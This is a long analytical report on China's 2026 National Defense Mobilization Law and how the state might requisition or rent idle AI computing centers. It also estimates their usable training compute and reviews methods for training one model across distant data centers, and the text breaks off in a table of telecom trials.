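China's legislature revised the 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1. 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) gives the official wording. Under Article 13, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on full or partial mobilization when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests are threatened. The president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, Article 14 lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, but they must report to it at the same time.

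The 2010 law did not include a threat to "development interests" among its grounds for mobilization. 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), an article from Taiwan, interprets the added term as covering overseas interests, economic development and technology supply chains. On that reading, Beijing could argue that American chip controls are enough of a threat to justify mobilization.

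But the law defines the purpose of mobilization more narrowly than the conditions that trigger it. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which is about moving quickly between peace and war and converting economic and social strength into "national defense capabilities". That could cover a model for military use, but on a natural reading it would not cover one meant to help Chinese companies compete with OpenAI. No Chinese court can overrule the Standing Committee, however, so the practical restraint is political. A public mobilization order would alarm foreign governments and investors, and Beijing has little reason to risk that when it could rent the computing time.

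The law's wording covers computing centers once mobilization has begun. Both the 2010 law and the April 2026 draft revision define civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. That definition clearly covers a center's building, servers and cards. It doesn't list computing time, which is a service, but the state would get that by taking the cards.

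Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) describes the final law as wide in scope, exempting only personal necessities and the property of care institutions. Datenna sells research on Chinese companies' military links, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but its account agrees with the draft.

The draft sets out the procedure:

1. The state decides to mobilize, and its reserve supplies can't meet the need in time.
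2. A unit of the armed forces, armed police or militia states what it needs.
3. A government at county level or above takes the resources, registers them and gives the owner a receipt.
4. After use, the government returns them. It pays fair compensation for anything lost or beyond repair, and for direct economic losses.

Under this procedure a civilian laboratory can't request the cards for itself. The armed forces would have to be the user, so a national training run by a company such as DeepSeek would need a military sponsor. The state can force owners who refuse or delay to comply, and may fine them. Officials who disobey mobilization orders face disciplinary action.

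Compensation for idle cards could be small, because an owner with no customers loses little income when the state takes them. Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020) makes governments at county level or above responsible for paying it. A city might therefore have to compensate a company it owns.

Chinese law distinguishes requisition (*zhengyong*), which is temporary use, from expropriation (*zhengshou*), which transfers ownership to the state. Chapter 10 of the old mobilization law covered only requisition (LexisNexis, *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2010), and the 2026 revision added expropriation. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the new term implies broader control over civilian firms and assets, according to Domino Theory's *new law prepares chinese society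 for wartime crisis*. But the revision largely brings the mobilization law into line with Article 51 of the National Defense Law, which already allowed both requisition and expropriation of equipment for mobilization.

The Civil Code gives Beijing less power over the centers in peacetime. Article 243 allows expropriation in the public interest, but only of land, buildings and other immovable property. The state could use it to take a center's building but not the servers inside. Article 245 allows the state to requisition movable property for urgent needs such as disaster relief and epidemic control, but the government must return the property after use and compensate the owner. A training run that officials plan for months is not an emergency of that kind. Both articles depend on other laws to define who may act and how.

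Beijing could also leave the cards with their owners and demand priority for its own work. Once mobilization begins, Article 49 of the new law requires suppliers of equipment, technology, data and software to put military research and production tasks first. It is debatable whether training a model counts as such a task, because the law's definition of military products covers equipment, materials and similar goods but doesn't mention software. If it does count, the state could use a busy cluster and the people who know how to run it, which would be more useful than an empty center whose staff have never managed a large job.

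The law does more to prepare for an emergency. Xu Kui, a professor at the National Defense University, told China Military Online in October 2026 that anyone included in a survey of mobilization potential now has a legal duty to supply information. Such surveys could tell the armed forces in advance which centers have usable cards. Hoffman argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the revision makes AI developers and infrastructure operators subject to wartime planning, and that China's legal system treats models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilize. If she is right, the government could use a finished model immediately in an emergency, which would be faster than seizing hundreds of centers to train a new one.

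### Has the state taken over failed centers?

Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser to the American think tank RAND, told MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that he expected the Chinese state to take over failed centers and pass them to more capable operators.

Some evidence supports the part about operators, since professional companies run some of the newest projects and outside engineers have revived at least one struggling center. But no clear case has surfaced of Beijing taking a failed center from a city and giving it to a central company. Work on Nongshang Environment's center in Guangzhou stopped when the money ran out, and Huxiu mentions no state rescue. In Jinan, the capital of Shandong, the city's own investment company is promoting a citywide computing network, planned on the scale of a 100,000-card cluster, which would keep control with the city.

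In October 2026, Guo was still proposing to turn computing centers into commercially run companies, modeled on the restructuring of China's power grid and railways. Those reforms created very large state companies, so his proposal could lead to the consolidation that Goodrich expected. But Guo's stated aim is to make the centers behave like businesses, and he doesn't call for the central government to seize them.

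Official statements also suggest that forced takeovers are unlikely. Zhang reports that the planning agency's June 2026 statement gave market forces the decisive role in the national computing network. A month earlier, however, Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) described the same network as a state-led push, with a vice premier inspecting progress at data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia.

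These accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. Chinese officials have described the market's role as decisive since 2013, but they count state companies as market participants. China Telecom could therefore buy a bankrupt city center without contradicting that policy. Ordering hundreds of owners to surrender their cards for one project would be much harder to reconcile with it. Beijing may also prefer to put new centers under the state telecom companies, as Bloomberg's sources expect, and leave the failed ones to the cities.

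Goodrich's prediction has come partly true for management but so far not for ownership. Bankruptcies could still change that, though they may not come soon. Loans for centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 may run for years, and banks and cities would often rather extend a loan than admit a loss.

### A worked case: 1,000 cards, a loan and some tenants

Suppose a company owns a center with 1,000 cards and has rented out 350 of them, or 35 percent, the middle of the 25 to 45 percent range that Guo gives for most state-owned centers of this size. A city investment company holds 70 percent of the shares and a server supplier holds 30 percent. The company owes a bank 100 million yuan, secured by the servers, which would now sell for only 60 million. Running the center costs 30 million yuan a year, or about 8.2 million for 100 days.

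**Renting.** The state rents the 650 free cards for 100 days at 5 yuan per card-hour:

650 × 2,400 hours × 5 yuan = 7.8 million yuan

The existing tenants pay 4.2 million yuan over the same period. Before loan payments and extra electricity, the center goes from a loss of 4.0 million yuan to a surplus of 3.8 million. The managers can sign within weeks, and the tenants stay. The bank has no reason to object, since the center is better able to pay the interest on its loan.

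**Using a telecom company.** The city owns most of this center, so Beijing can't transfer it to China Telecom just by giving the company an order. It can encourage China Telecom to offer a management contract. Under that contract, the city and the supplier keep their shares, the bank keeps its collateral, and China Telecom's engineers prepare the cluster. This might take a few months, mostly to agree on who pays for repairs and who gets the extra income.

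The city's 70 percent stake is enough to approve a merger. With 60 percent, it would need the supplier's vote. The merged company inherits the tenants' contracts and the whole loan of 100 million yuan, while the servers are worth 60 million. If the bank demands immediate repayment, the central operator has to find the full amount. It will probably ask the city to cover the 40 million yuan difference or the bank to write some of it off, and those negotiations could easily take a year.

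Even if the state bought only the servers, the bank would want the entire 60 million yuan before it released its claim, and the city's company would still owe 40 million yuan and have no business.

After a mobilization order, the local government could requisition all 1,000 cards within days and give the company a receipt. Tenants renting 350 of the cards would lose access to them, and the company's loan would keep accruing interest. If the state expropriated the servers, Article 390 of the Civil Code would give the bank first claim on the compensation. If the compensation were 60 million yuan, the bank would take all of it and the company would still owe 40 million.

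The state could lease the 650 unused cards for 7.8 million yuan and leave the debt with the city. A full takeover would also give it the other 350 cards, which already have users, and the right to move the servers elsewhere.

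## How to estimate what the idle capacity would add to one training run

Renting 650 unused cards from one center is cheap and fairly easy. But a frontier model needs tens of thousands of cards for months, so the value of the idle centers depends on how many unused cards China has and how much training computation they could do together. No official body has published that figure. Simple multiplication gives a first estimate, but the amounts then subtracted from it rest mostly on judgment.

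### The formula

usable operations = idle cards × peak speed per card × MFU × seconds

GPT-4 offers a way to check the formula and its MFU, the useful share of peak speed, because estimates exist for both its hardware and its total operations. CAICT's figure of 25,000 A100s for 100 days gives the most the cards could have done:

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 operations

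Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts the operations used to train GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. That is 31 percent of the maximum. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either figure, so this is only a rough check, but it makes 30 percent a sensible MFU for borrowed cards. CAICT's 40 to 50 percent is for good clusters, and few idle centers are likely to qualify.

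The calculations below assume a 90-day run. GPT-4 trained for 100 days and Llama 3 for 54. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A government could train for 180 days and double every result in this section, but that would delay the model's release by three months.

### Two starting figures, 16 times apart

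The card-hour data that Huxiu credits to CAICT leave 2.4 billion card-hours unused in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the equivalent of about 274,000 cards that were idle all year. Assume that each has a peak speed of 320 teraFLOPS (0.32 PFLOPS), slightly more than an A100:

274,000 × 3.2 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations

The other obvious starting point is the national total. Guo gives 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026 and says that only 36.8 percent of the country's AI computing is in use. If 63 percent is idle, the same assumptions give:

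0.63 × 2.185 × 10^21 × 0.30 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations

An estimate based on the national total would suggest that the idle centers could train several of the largest models of 2026, but an estimate based on the card-hour data would be too low for even a single one. Both use the same idle share, MFU and number of days, and differ only in the amount of computing that the idle share is multiplied by.

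The national total is the wrong base for estimating idle capacity because it includes the clusters of Alibaba, Tencent and other companies that can't get enough cards. The 36.8 percent utilization rate comes from a part of the market equal to about 434,000 cards. Applying it to the national total treats 63 percent of Alibaba's computing as idle when almost none of it is.

Huawei's sales show how large this error is. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI article, reports estimated sales of 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B cards by the end of March 2026. It rates a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, or roughly 750 teraFLOPS. If a 910B delivers 320 teraFLOPS, these cards have a combined peak of about 870 EFLOPS, or 40 percent of the June total. Guo reports that centers with Ascend cards run close to full load, yet the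 calculation from the national total counts almost 550 EFLOPS of Ascend capacity as idle.

The idle share and the total also have different dates. The idle share is for 2025, while the total is for mid-2026, after a year in which capacity almost tripled.

### What a center of each size can train

CAICT's size thresholds are 10,000 cards for pretraining a model of more than 100 billion parameters, and about 100 PFLOPS for fine-tuning a smaller one. The reason for the gap is mostly time. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens, the amount of text that China Mobile used for its Jiutian model. At six operations per parameter and token, training takes 9 × 10^24 operations. With cards of 320 teraFLOPS and an MFU of 30 percent, the two kinds of center would need:

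| Job | Center of 100 PFLOPS | Cluster of 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 9.5 years | 109 days |
| Fine-tune 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens | 39 hours | Just over 1 hour |

The small center could hold the larger model in memory. Training 100 billion parameters takes about 1.6 terabytes for the parameters and the values used to update them, and the center's 320 A100s have at least 12.8 terabytes. But training would take so long that the model would be obsolete when it was finished.

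A cluster of 10,000 A100s has a peak of 3,120 PFLOPS, so on paper about 31 centers of 100 PFLOPS equal one such cluster. Equaling 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 75. The 20 centers on Wuxi's platform have a total of 3,555 PFLOPS, an average of 178 each. If every card were free, these 20 separate sites could together offer the equivalent of one cluster of 10,000 A100s.

China already had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards each at the end of 2025, according to the official count that 赵 reported. The ones CAICT describes belong mainly to telecom and AI companies, including China Mobile (in Hohhot and Harbin), China Telecom (in Shanghai), Alibaba and Baidu.

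The 42 clusters contain at least 420,000 cards, nearly as many as the 434,000 that the card-hour data cover. This is another sign that those data leave out many of the large clusters.

Even if each of the 42 clusters had only 10,000 cards of 320 teraFLOPS, it could carry out about 7.5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Together they could carry out 3 × 10^26, more than all the idle card-hours could provide before any deductions. A national run that needed this much capacity could start with a few of these clusters, but most of them are used for other work.

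### From idle hours to usable cards

The 2 × 10^26 estimate from the card-hour data assumes that every idle hour is useful for pretraining. Four deductions bring it closer to what an organizer could use. Published evidence shows the direction of each deduction but seldom its size, so the table gives low, central and high values.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle card-hours in 2025 | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion | Sourced: Huxiu, crediting CAICT |
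| Peak speed per card | 320 teraFLOPS | 320 teraFLOPS | 320 teraFLOPS | Assumed |
| MFU | 30% | 30% | 30% | Assumed; consistent with GPT-4 |
| Length of run | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | Assumed |
| Share in centers that are large enough | 30% | 50% | 70% | Assumed |
| Share with suitable chips | 20% | 40% | 60% | Assumed; Guo reports that minor brands are mostly idle |
| Share left after network losses | 50% | 70% | 90% | Low value from Tencent, high value from CAICT; central value assumed |
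| Share of idle time on cards free around the clock | 30% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| **Share left after all four deductions** | **0.9%** | **7%** | **30%** | Calculated |
| **Equivalent number of cards** | **2,500** | **19,000** | **83,000** | Calculated |
| **Usable operations** | **2 × 10^24** | **1.4 × 10^25** | **6 × 10^25** | Calculated |

**Size.** The estimate includes centers with about 1,000 cards or more, assuming an organizer could link them. Requiring each center to meet CAICT's threshold for large models by itself would exclude almost all the idle capacity, since even a 10,000-card cluster with 65 percent of its cards free has only 6,500 available. Losses from distance would be subtracted afterwards.

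No source shows how idle cards are distributed by center size. Wuxi's average of 178 PFLOPS equals about 570 A100s, which suggests that many local centers would fail even the looser test. Keeping half the idle capacity leaves the equivalent of 137,000 cards.

An organizer would want AI cards that are fast enough, have working training software and exist in large numbers. Few Nvidia or Ascend cards are idle, so most of the pool probably comes from other brands.

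Some clusters built from those brands' chips can train large models. CAICT tested a 10,000-card cluster of Baidu's Kunlun chips and found that it could train several models of more than 100 billion parameters at once. Moore Threads' cluster reportedly achieves 91 percent of the ideal speedup from adding machines, for models of 70 to 130 billion parameters. In both cases, the company that designed the chips could tune the cluster itself.

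A pool of leftover cards is much harder to use. Shandong Mobile, for example, runs 304 Tiangai 150 cards and 720 of the older Tiangai 100, both from the small Chinese maker Iluvatar CoreX. The two models work as one pool for inference. A national run would need thousands more of the same cards or a way to combine them with other brands. Guo warns that connecting different makers' chips sharply reduces efficiency, so an organizer would probably choose one or two chip families and leave the rest. The central value of 40 percent leaves 55,000 cards.

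The low value for internal networks comes from Tencent's finding that losing 0.1 percent of data packets can halve a large job's efficiency. For the high value, CAICT reports that clusters with high-performance networks can keep more than 90 percent of the ideal gain from adding machines.

This loss is easy to subtract twice, because an MFU of 30 percent is already a third below the 45 percent of a good cluster, and a mediocre network is a common reason for such a gap. The network deduction should cover only centers that would fall short of 30 percent. Someone who starts from 45 percent should deduct more. With 70 percent left, the estimate falls to 38,000 cards.

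A total of unused card-hours doesn't show whether cards are free all day or only at night. Suppose a center has 100 cards that all work from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. each day. They are idle for the other 15 hours, so the center records 1,500 unused card-hours daily, the same as if 62 or 63 cards were never used. But none of the cards is available for a training run that needs them around the clock for three months.

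If the whole center emptied at 5 p.m., the operator could save the job each morning and restart it each evening. That wouldn't work at a center whose customers come and go at different times. If we assume that half the idle time is on cards that are free around the clock, 19,000 cards remain. They could perform 1.4 × 10^25 operations in the 90 days, about as many as two clusters of the minimum size.

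If every city kept records like Xiamen's, officials could replace the assumed deductions for chips and hours with counts.

### Why the estimate could be too low

The central estimate multiplies the four shares, which assumes that the problems are unrelated. They are probably related, because a small center is also more likely to have rare chips and a poor network. If the same cards fail several tests, fewer are lost in total. With complete overlap, only the strictest test would matter, and 40 percent of the idle capacity would be usable instead of 7 percent. That would be 110,000 cards and 8 × 10^25 operations.

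The card-hour figure is also for 2025, and the country's AI capacity grew about 3.3-fold between June 2025 and September 2026. If the idle pool grew at the same rate, the central estimate would rise to almost 5 × 10^25. The pool may have grown more slowly, because demand for inference has risen and the largest companies take many of the best new cards.

The records may also miss idle centers that never offered their cards for rent. An estimate can allow for this by starting from the national total and removing the groups most likely to be busy. The state telecom companies and public cloud companies together have 53 percent of the market. The estimate assumes that they also have 53 percent of the capacity, with none to spare. The remaining 47 percent belongs to computing service firms and local state platforms. If 63 percent of that is idle, the idle part could do about 1.5 × 10^27 operations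 in 90 days before the four deductions, and about 10^26 after them.

That estimate is generous, because leading service firms such as Paratera are nearly full and market share may not equal share of the cards. It is still useful as an upper figure, since a result far above 10^26 would need favorable values for several factors at once.

The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the speed of the cards. If the idle pool is mostly older inference cards, the average could be well below 320 teraFLOPS, and many of those cards would be unsuitable for training anyway. H100s would run at three times that speed, but few are likely to be idle.

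### Comparison with frontier runs in 2026

Bhatia reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations in total, about 48 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI ranks xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but that ranking appears to predate Astra. The table compares these runs with the central and generous estimates.

| Model | Training operations | Central estimate (1.4 × 10^25) | Generous estimate (10^26) |
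|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About two-thirds of a run | Nearly 5 runs |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | More than 14% of a run | At least 1 run |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 3% of a run | 20% of a run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | Just over 1% of a run | About 10% of a run |

The row for Claude, Anthropic's series of models, is the surprising one. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the 10^26 figure covers both pretraining and post-training.

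McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26. He assumes about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. These guesses are uncertain. He earlier put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, but now thinks that several of them fell below 10^26.

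The idle capacity would look smaller measured against a forecast based only on past growth than against the published 2026 figures. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest run at the end of 2026. Astra used about a fifth of that, though larger unreleased models may exist.

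A run of 10^26 operations is also no longer exceptional. Grok 3 was the first model to pass that mark, in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

China wouldn't necessarily match a Claude model by using the same number of operations, because the result also depends on data and methods that Anthropic keeps secret. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before post-training. The number of operations measures only the computation used to train a model, and a national run with weaker methods would need more operations to reach the same loss.

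Chinese models are a less demanding comparison. China Mobile's Jiutian has 200 billion parameters, so training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations if the model uses every parameter for every token. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens took roughly 5 × 10^24 operations. Under the central estimate, the idle cards could complete most of one Jiutian run or about three Qwen3 runs, which is enough for serious model development but far short of Astra.

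A single large center could contribute far more. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They think about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs operate there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. At an MFU of 30 percent, these cards could do about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

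That is 13 times the central estimate for the country's idle card-hours. The cards occupy three buildings and probably serve many customers, so Huawei might not be able to put all of them on one job. But even a tenth of Horinger would add more than the central estimate, and the organizer would deal with only one owner, one main type of chip and one site.

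## How to test whether distant centers could train one model together

Huawei's cards in Horinger are on one campus, while the idle cards are spread across cities and counties all over China. If the roughly 19,000 usable cards in the central estimate came from 50 centers, each center would supply about 380, and all 50 would have to work on the same model for three months.

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists three conditions that large-scale training normally depends on: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one operator. A pool of idle centers would meet none of them. Engineers have found ways to work around each condition, but no published trial has yet used 10,000 cards with all three missing.

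### What the cards send each other

Most large runs use data parallelism, in which groups of cards train identical copies of the model on different text. After each batch, each group computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the predictions. The groups exchange and average their gradients, and each makes the same change to its copy.

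No center can update its copy of the model until the gradients from all the centers have been averaged. If 49 centers take 4 seconds to calculate their gradients and one takes 6, every step lasts at least 6 seconds, and the 49 faster centers spend at least a third of that time waiting.

A large model doesn't fit on one card, so engineers also divide up each copy. In tensor parallelism, several cards share the work of a single layer. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, explains that these cards must exchange results within microseconds. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to cross one kilometer of fiber, so the cards have to be in the same building. The white paper limits tensor parallelism to a single server.

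### How long one exchange takes

The time to exchange gradients is roughly their size divided by the speed of the link, plus the delay in the fiber. At two bytes per number, the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits.

| Model | Size of gradients | At 800 Gb/s | At 100 Gb/s | At 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 1.4 seconds | 11 seconds | 112 seconds |
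| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 20 seconds | 160 seconds | 27 minutes |

Over 2,000 kilometers, the fiber adds 0.01 seconds of delay in each direction. Sending the smaller model's gradients takes 140 times as long even on the fastest link in the table, so bandwidth usually matters far more than distance.

Distance matters more when an exchange has many rounds. In a common method, the sites form a ring and pass partial sums from neighbor to neighbor. With 50 sites this takes 98 rounds, and each site sends nearly twice the gradients' size in data. If neighbors were 2,000 kilometers apart, the delays would add up to about a second per exchange.

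Whether 1.4 or 11 seconds is acceptable depends on how long the cards calculate between exchanges. Suppose the 19,000 cards train the 70-billion-parameter model on batches of 16 million tokens. At 320 teraFLOPS per card and an MFU of 30 percent, the calculation takes:

6 × 70 billion × 16 million ÷ (19,000 × 3.2 × 10^14 × 0.30) ≈ 3.7 seconds

If the cards wait during the exchange, they work 72 percent of the time with 800 Gb/s links and 25 percent with 100 Gb/s links. Software can send the gradients of some layers while the cards are still working on others, which could eliminate much of the wait at 800 Gb/s, where the exchange takes 1.4 seconds. At 100 Gb/s, the exchange takes 11 seconds and the computation takes 3.7, so the cards would still wait at least 7 seconds.

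A bigger model doesn't change the ratio of computation to gradients if it uses all its parameters for every token, because both grow together. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token are harder to train across distant sites, because they do less computation for the same volume of gradients. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, does only about a tenth as much as a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. Larger batches help because the sites exchange gradients once per batch, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more from each step.

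### Putting different layers in different centers

Pipeline parallelism avoids sending gradients between cities. One center holds the first layers of the model and another holds the rest. For each piece of text, the first center sends its last layer's output across the link, and the second sends back corrections. *CrossPipe* (2025) compares ways of training across data centers and finds pipeline parallelism the most feasible.

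The traffic depends on the amount of text and the width of the layers rather than on the number of parameters. For layers 8,192 numbers wide and a batch of 16 million tokens, it comes to about 262 gigabytes in each direction, more than the 200 gigabytes of gradients in a model with 100 billion parameters. But the traffic is spread throughout the step, so a center can send one piece of text while it works on the next. 周 and colleagues consider tens of gigabits per second enough for a pipeline. That holds for small jobs, but 19,000 cards training a 100-billion-parameter model would finish a step in about 5 seconds and need about 400 gigabits per second.

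Pipelines also leave cards idle while they wait for the first pieces of a batch. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment on Huawei's Ascend hardware that cut this idle share by up to 79 percent by overlapping calculation with transmission between data centers.

This method suits two or three centers. In a chain of 50, each center would hold layers that no other center had, so a power cut at one would stop the whole run.

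### Exchanging less often

A Google DeepMind team took a different approach and made the exchanges rare. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each group of machines train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacted the others. Applied to computing centers, one round works like this:

1. Every center starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each center trains its copy on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps. Its cards exchange gradients at every step, but only over the center's internal network.
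3. Each center subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result sums up what 500 steps have changed.
4. The centers average these differences.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared model, carrying over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Every center receives the new version.

In symbols, with *k* centers:

new model = OuterOpt(old model, average over *k* centers of [old model − center's model])

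In the example above, 500 steps take about 31 minutes, so an 11-second exchange after them takes up 0.6 percent of the time instead of three-quarters. A center with a 10 Gb/s line would lose only about 6 percent. The coordinator needs a faster connection, because 50 centers together send it 7 terabytes per round, which takes 70 seconds at 800 Gb/s.

The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Douillard and colleagues measured this effect using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. With eight groups and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same computing and time reached 15.30. Ordinary training that used the same computing for eight times as many small steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised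 DiLoCo's perplexity by 2.9 percent.

One result is less encouraging for a pool of 50 centers. Going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, and 16 groups did slightly better than 64. Ordinary training also gains less as batches grow, and a large model can use more text per round than a tiny one. The experiment therefore can't settle the matter for models hundreds of times larger, but it is a reason not to assume that a model trained across 50 centers will learn 50 times as much as one trained at a single center.

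### Later versions of DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to divide the model into pieces and synchronize them one at a time while training continues. This spreads the traffic more evenly over the round, but all centers still have to train at the same pace.

Google removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Its coordinator, which runs on ordinary processors, updates the shared model once a minimum number of groups have sent their results, waiting briefly for others if there is time to spare. Groups that have processed more text get more weight, and a group that has been offline catches up when it returns.

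The method seems to work better as models grow. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo improves predictably with model size, and a Google team reported the same pattern in 2026. The team's models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, each trained by eight groups, did as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way.

Each center needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model, unless it shares one with other centers. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.1 terabytes and one with a trillion needs 16 terabytes. A center with 380 cards of 40 gigabytes each has about 15 terabytes, enough for the smaller model but not the larger. Small centers could share a copy by forming a pipeline. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) tests this arrangement with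 compressed traffic and finds a modest loss of quality, but its largest model had only 1 billion parameters.

### The largest runs so far

Several groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, used only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train. The model far outperformed the earlier internet-trained models and was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on single clusters. The single-cluster models include Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distributing the training.

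A Chinese run reported in *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to what a national project would need. Researchers from the National University of Defense Technology, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days. They used up to nine clusters with 10,112 cards in total, joined by links of only 10 to 25 Gb/s.

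The system follows the same principle as DiLoCo but lets each cluster send its parameters when it is ready. Each cluster trained alone for about two hours, then sent its parameters to 16 ordinary servers and collected the updated model. This exchange took about 440 seconds in the slowest clusters, or 6 percent of the two hours. With ordinary data parallelism, the clusters would have had to exchange gradients at every step, and each exchange would have taken 64 seconds on even the fastest of these links.

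The finished model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on all seven tests that Li and colleagues report, and roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They didn't train an identical model on one cluster for comparison, so their method's effect on the model's quality is uncertain. They did run a controlled test with a 14-billion-parameter model and 16 simulated clusters. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, their method scored 76.1, against 77.1 for ordinary training and 73.4 for DiLoCo. It lost about two points on a reading test and gained three on a reasoning test.

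The run used about 15 percent of its clusters' theoretical capacity, even though its overhead was 6 percent. It needed about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, while all nine clusters running at their theoretical peak for 33 days could have done 9.3 × 10^24. Clusters joined and left along the way, so the MFU of those at work was higher, though it may still have been below the 30 percent assumed for the idle centers.

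The run also used about a tenth of the compute in the central estimate for the idle pool, and roughly one seven-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Joining clusters over low-bandwidth links therefore works at the scale of a serious Chinese model, but not yet at the frontier.

Training across unlike machines can badly reduce model quality. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a small team's run on three supercomputers with different hardware, networks and waiting lists. Communication took only 6 percent of the time, but perplexity was 34.7, worse than the 28.2 from central training, so low communication overhead is not evidence of a good model. The model was small and the team tested only one arrangement, so better tuning might close much of the gap.

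### What the Chinese telecom companies have tried

China's telecom companies have mostly kept ordinary training methods and bought faster links. China Telecom first trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 cards over 120 kilometers of fiber, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe what is probably the same network in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. They kept the loss of speed to 3 percent by limiting how fast individual servers could send data and giving urgent packets priority.

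Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* describes a later trial over 500 kilometers of fiber. The two ends were in Beijing and neighboring Tianjin, so China Telecom looped the cable to reach that length. The looping doesn't matter much for testing delay, but it leaves out the many networks and repair crews that a real long route involves. The system could switch to another route within 50 milliseconds if a fiber broke.

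CAICT reports trials by the other two companies. China Unicom used its Lingang center in Shanghai, and China Mobile ran its trial at Luquan, in Hebei, with the equipment makers H3C and Lumentum.

| Trial | Cards | Parameters | Fiber distance | Link between sites | Speed relative to one center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
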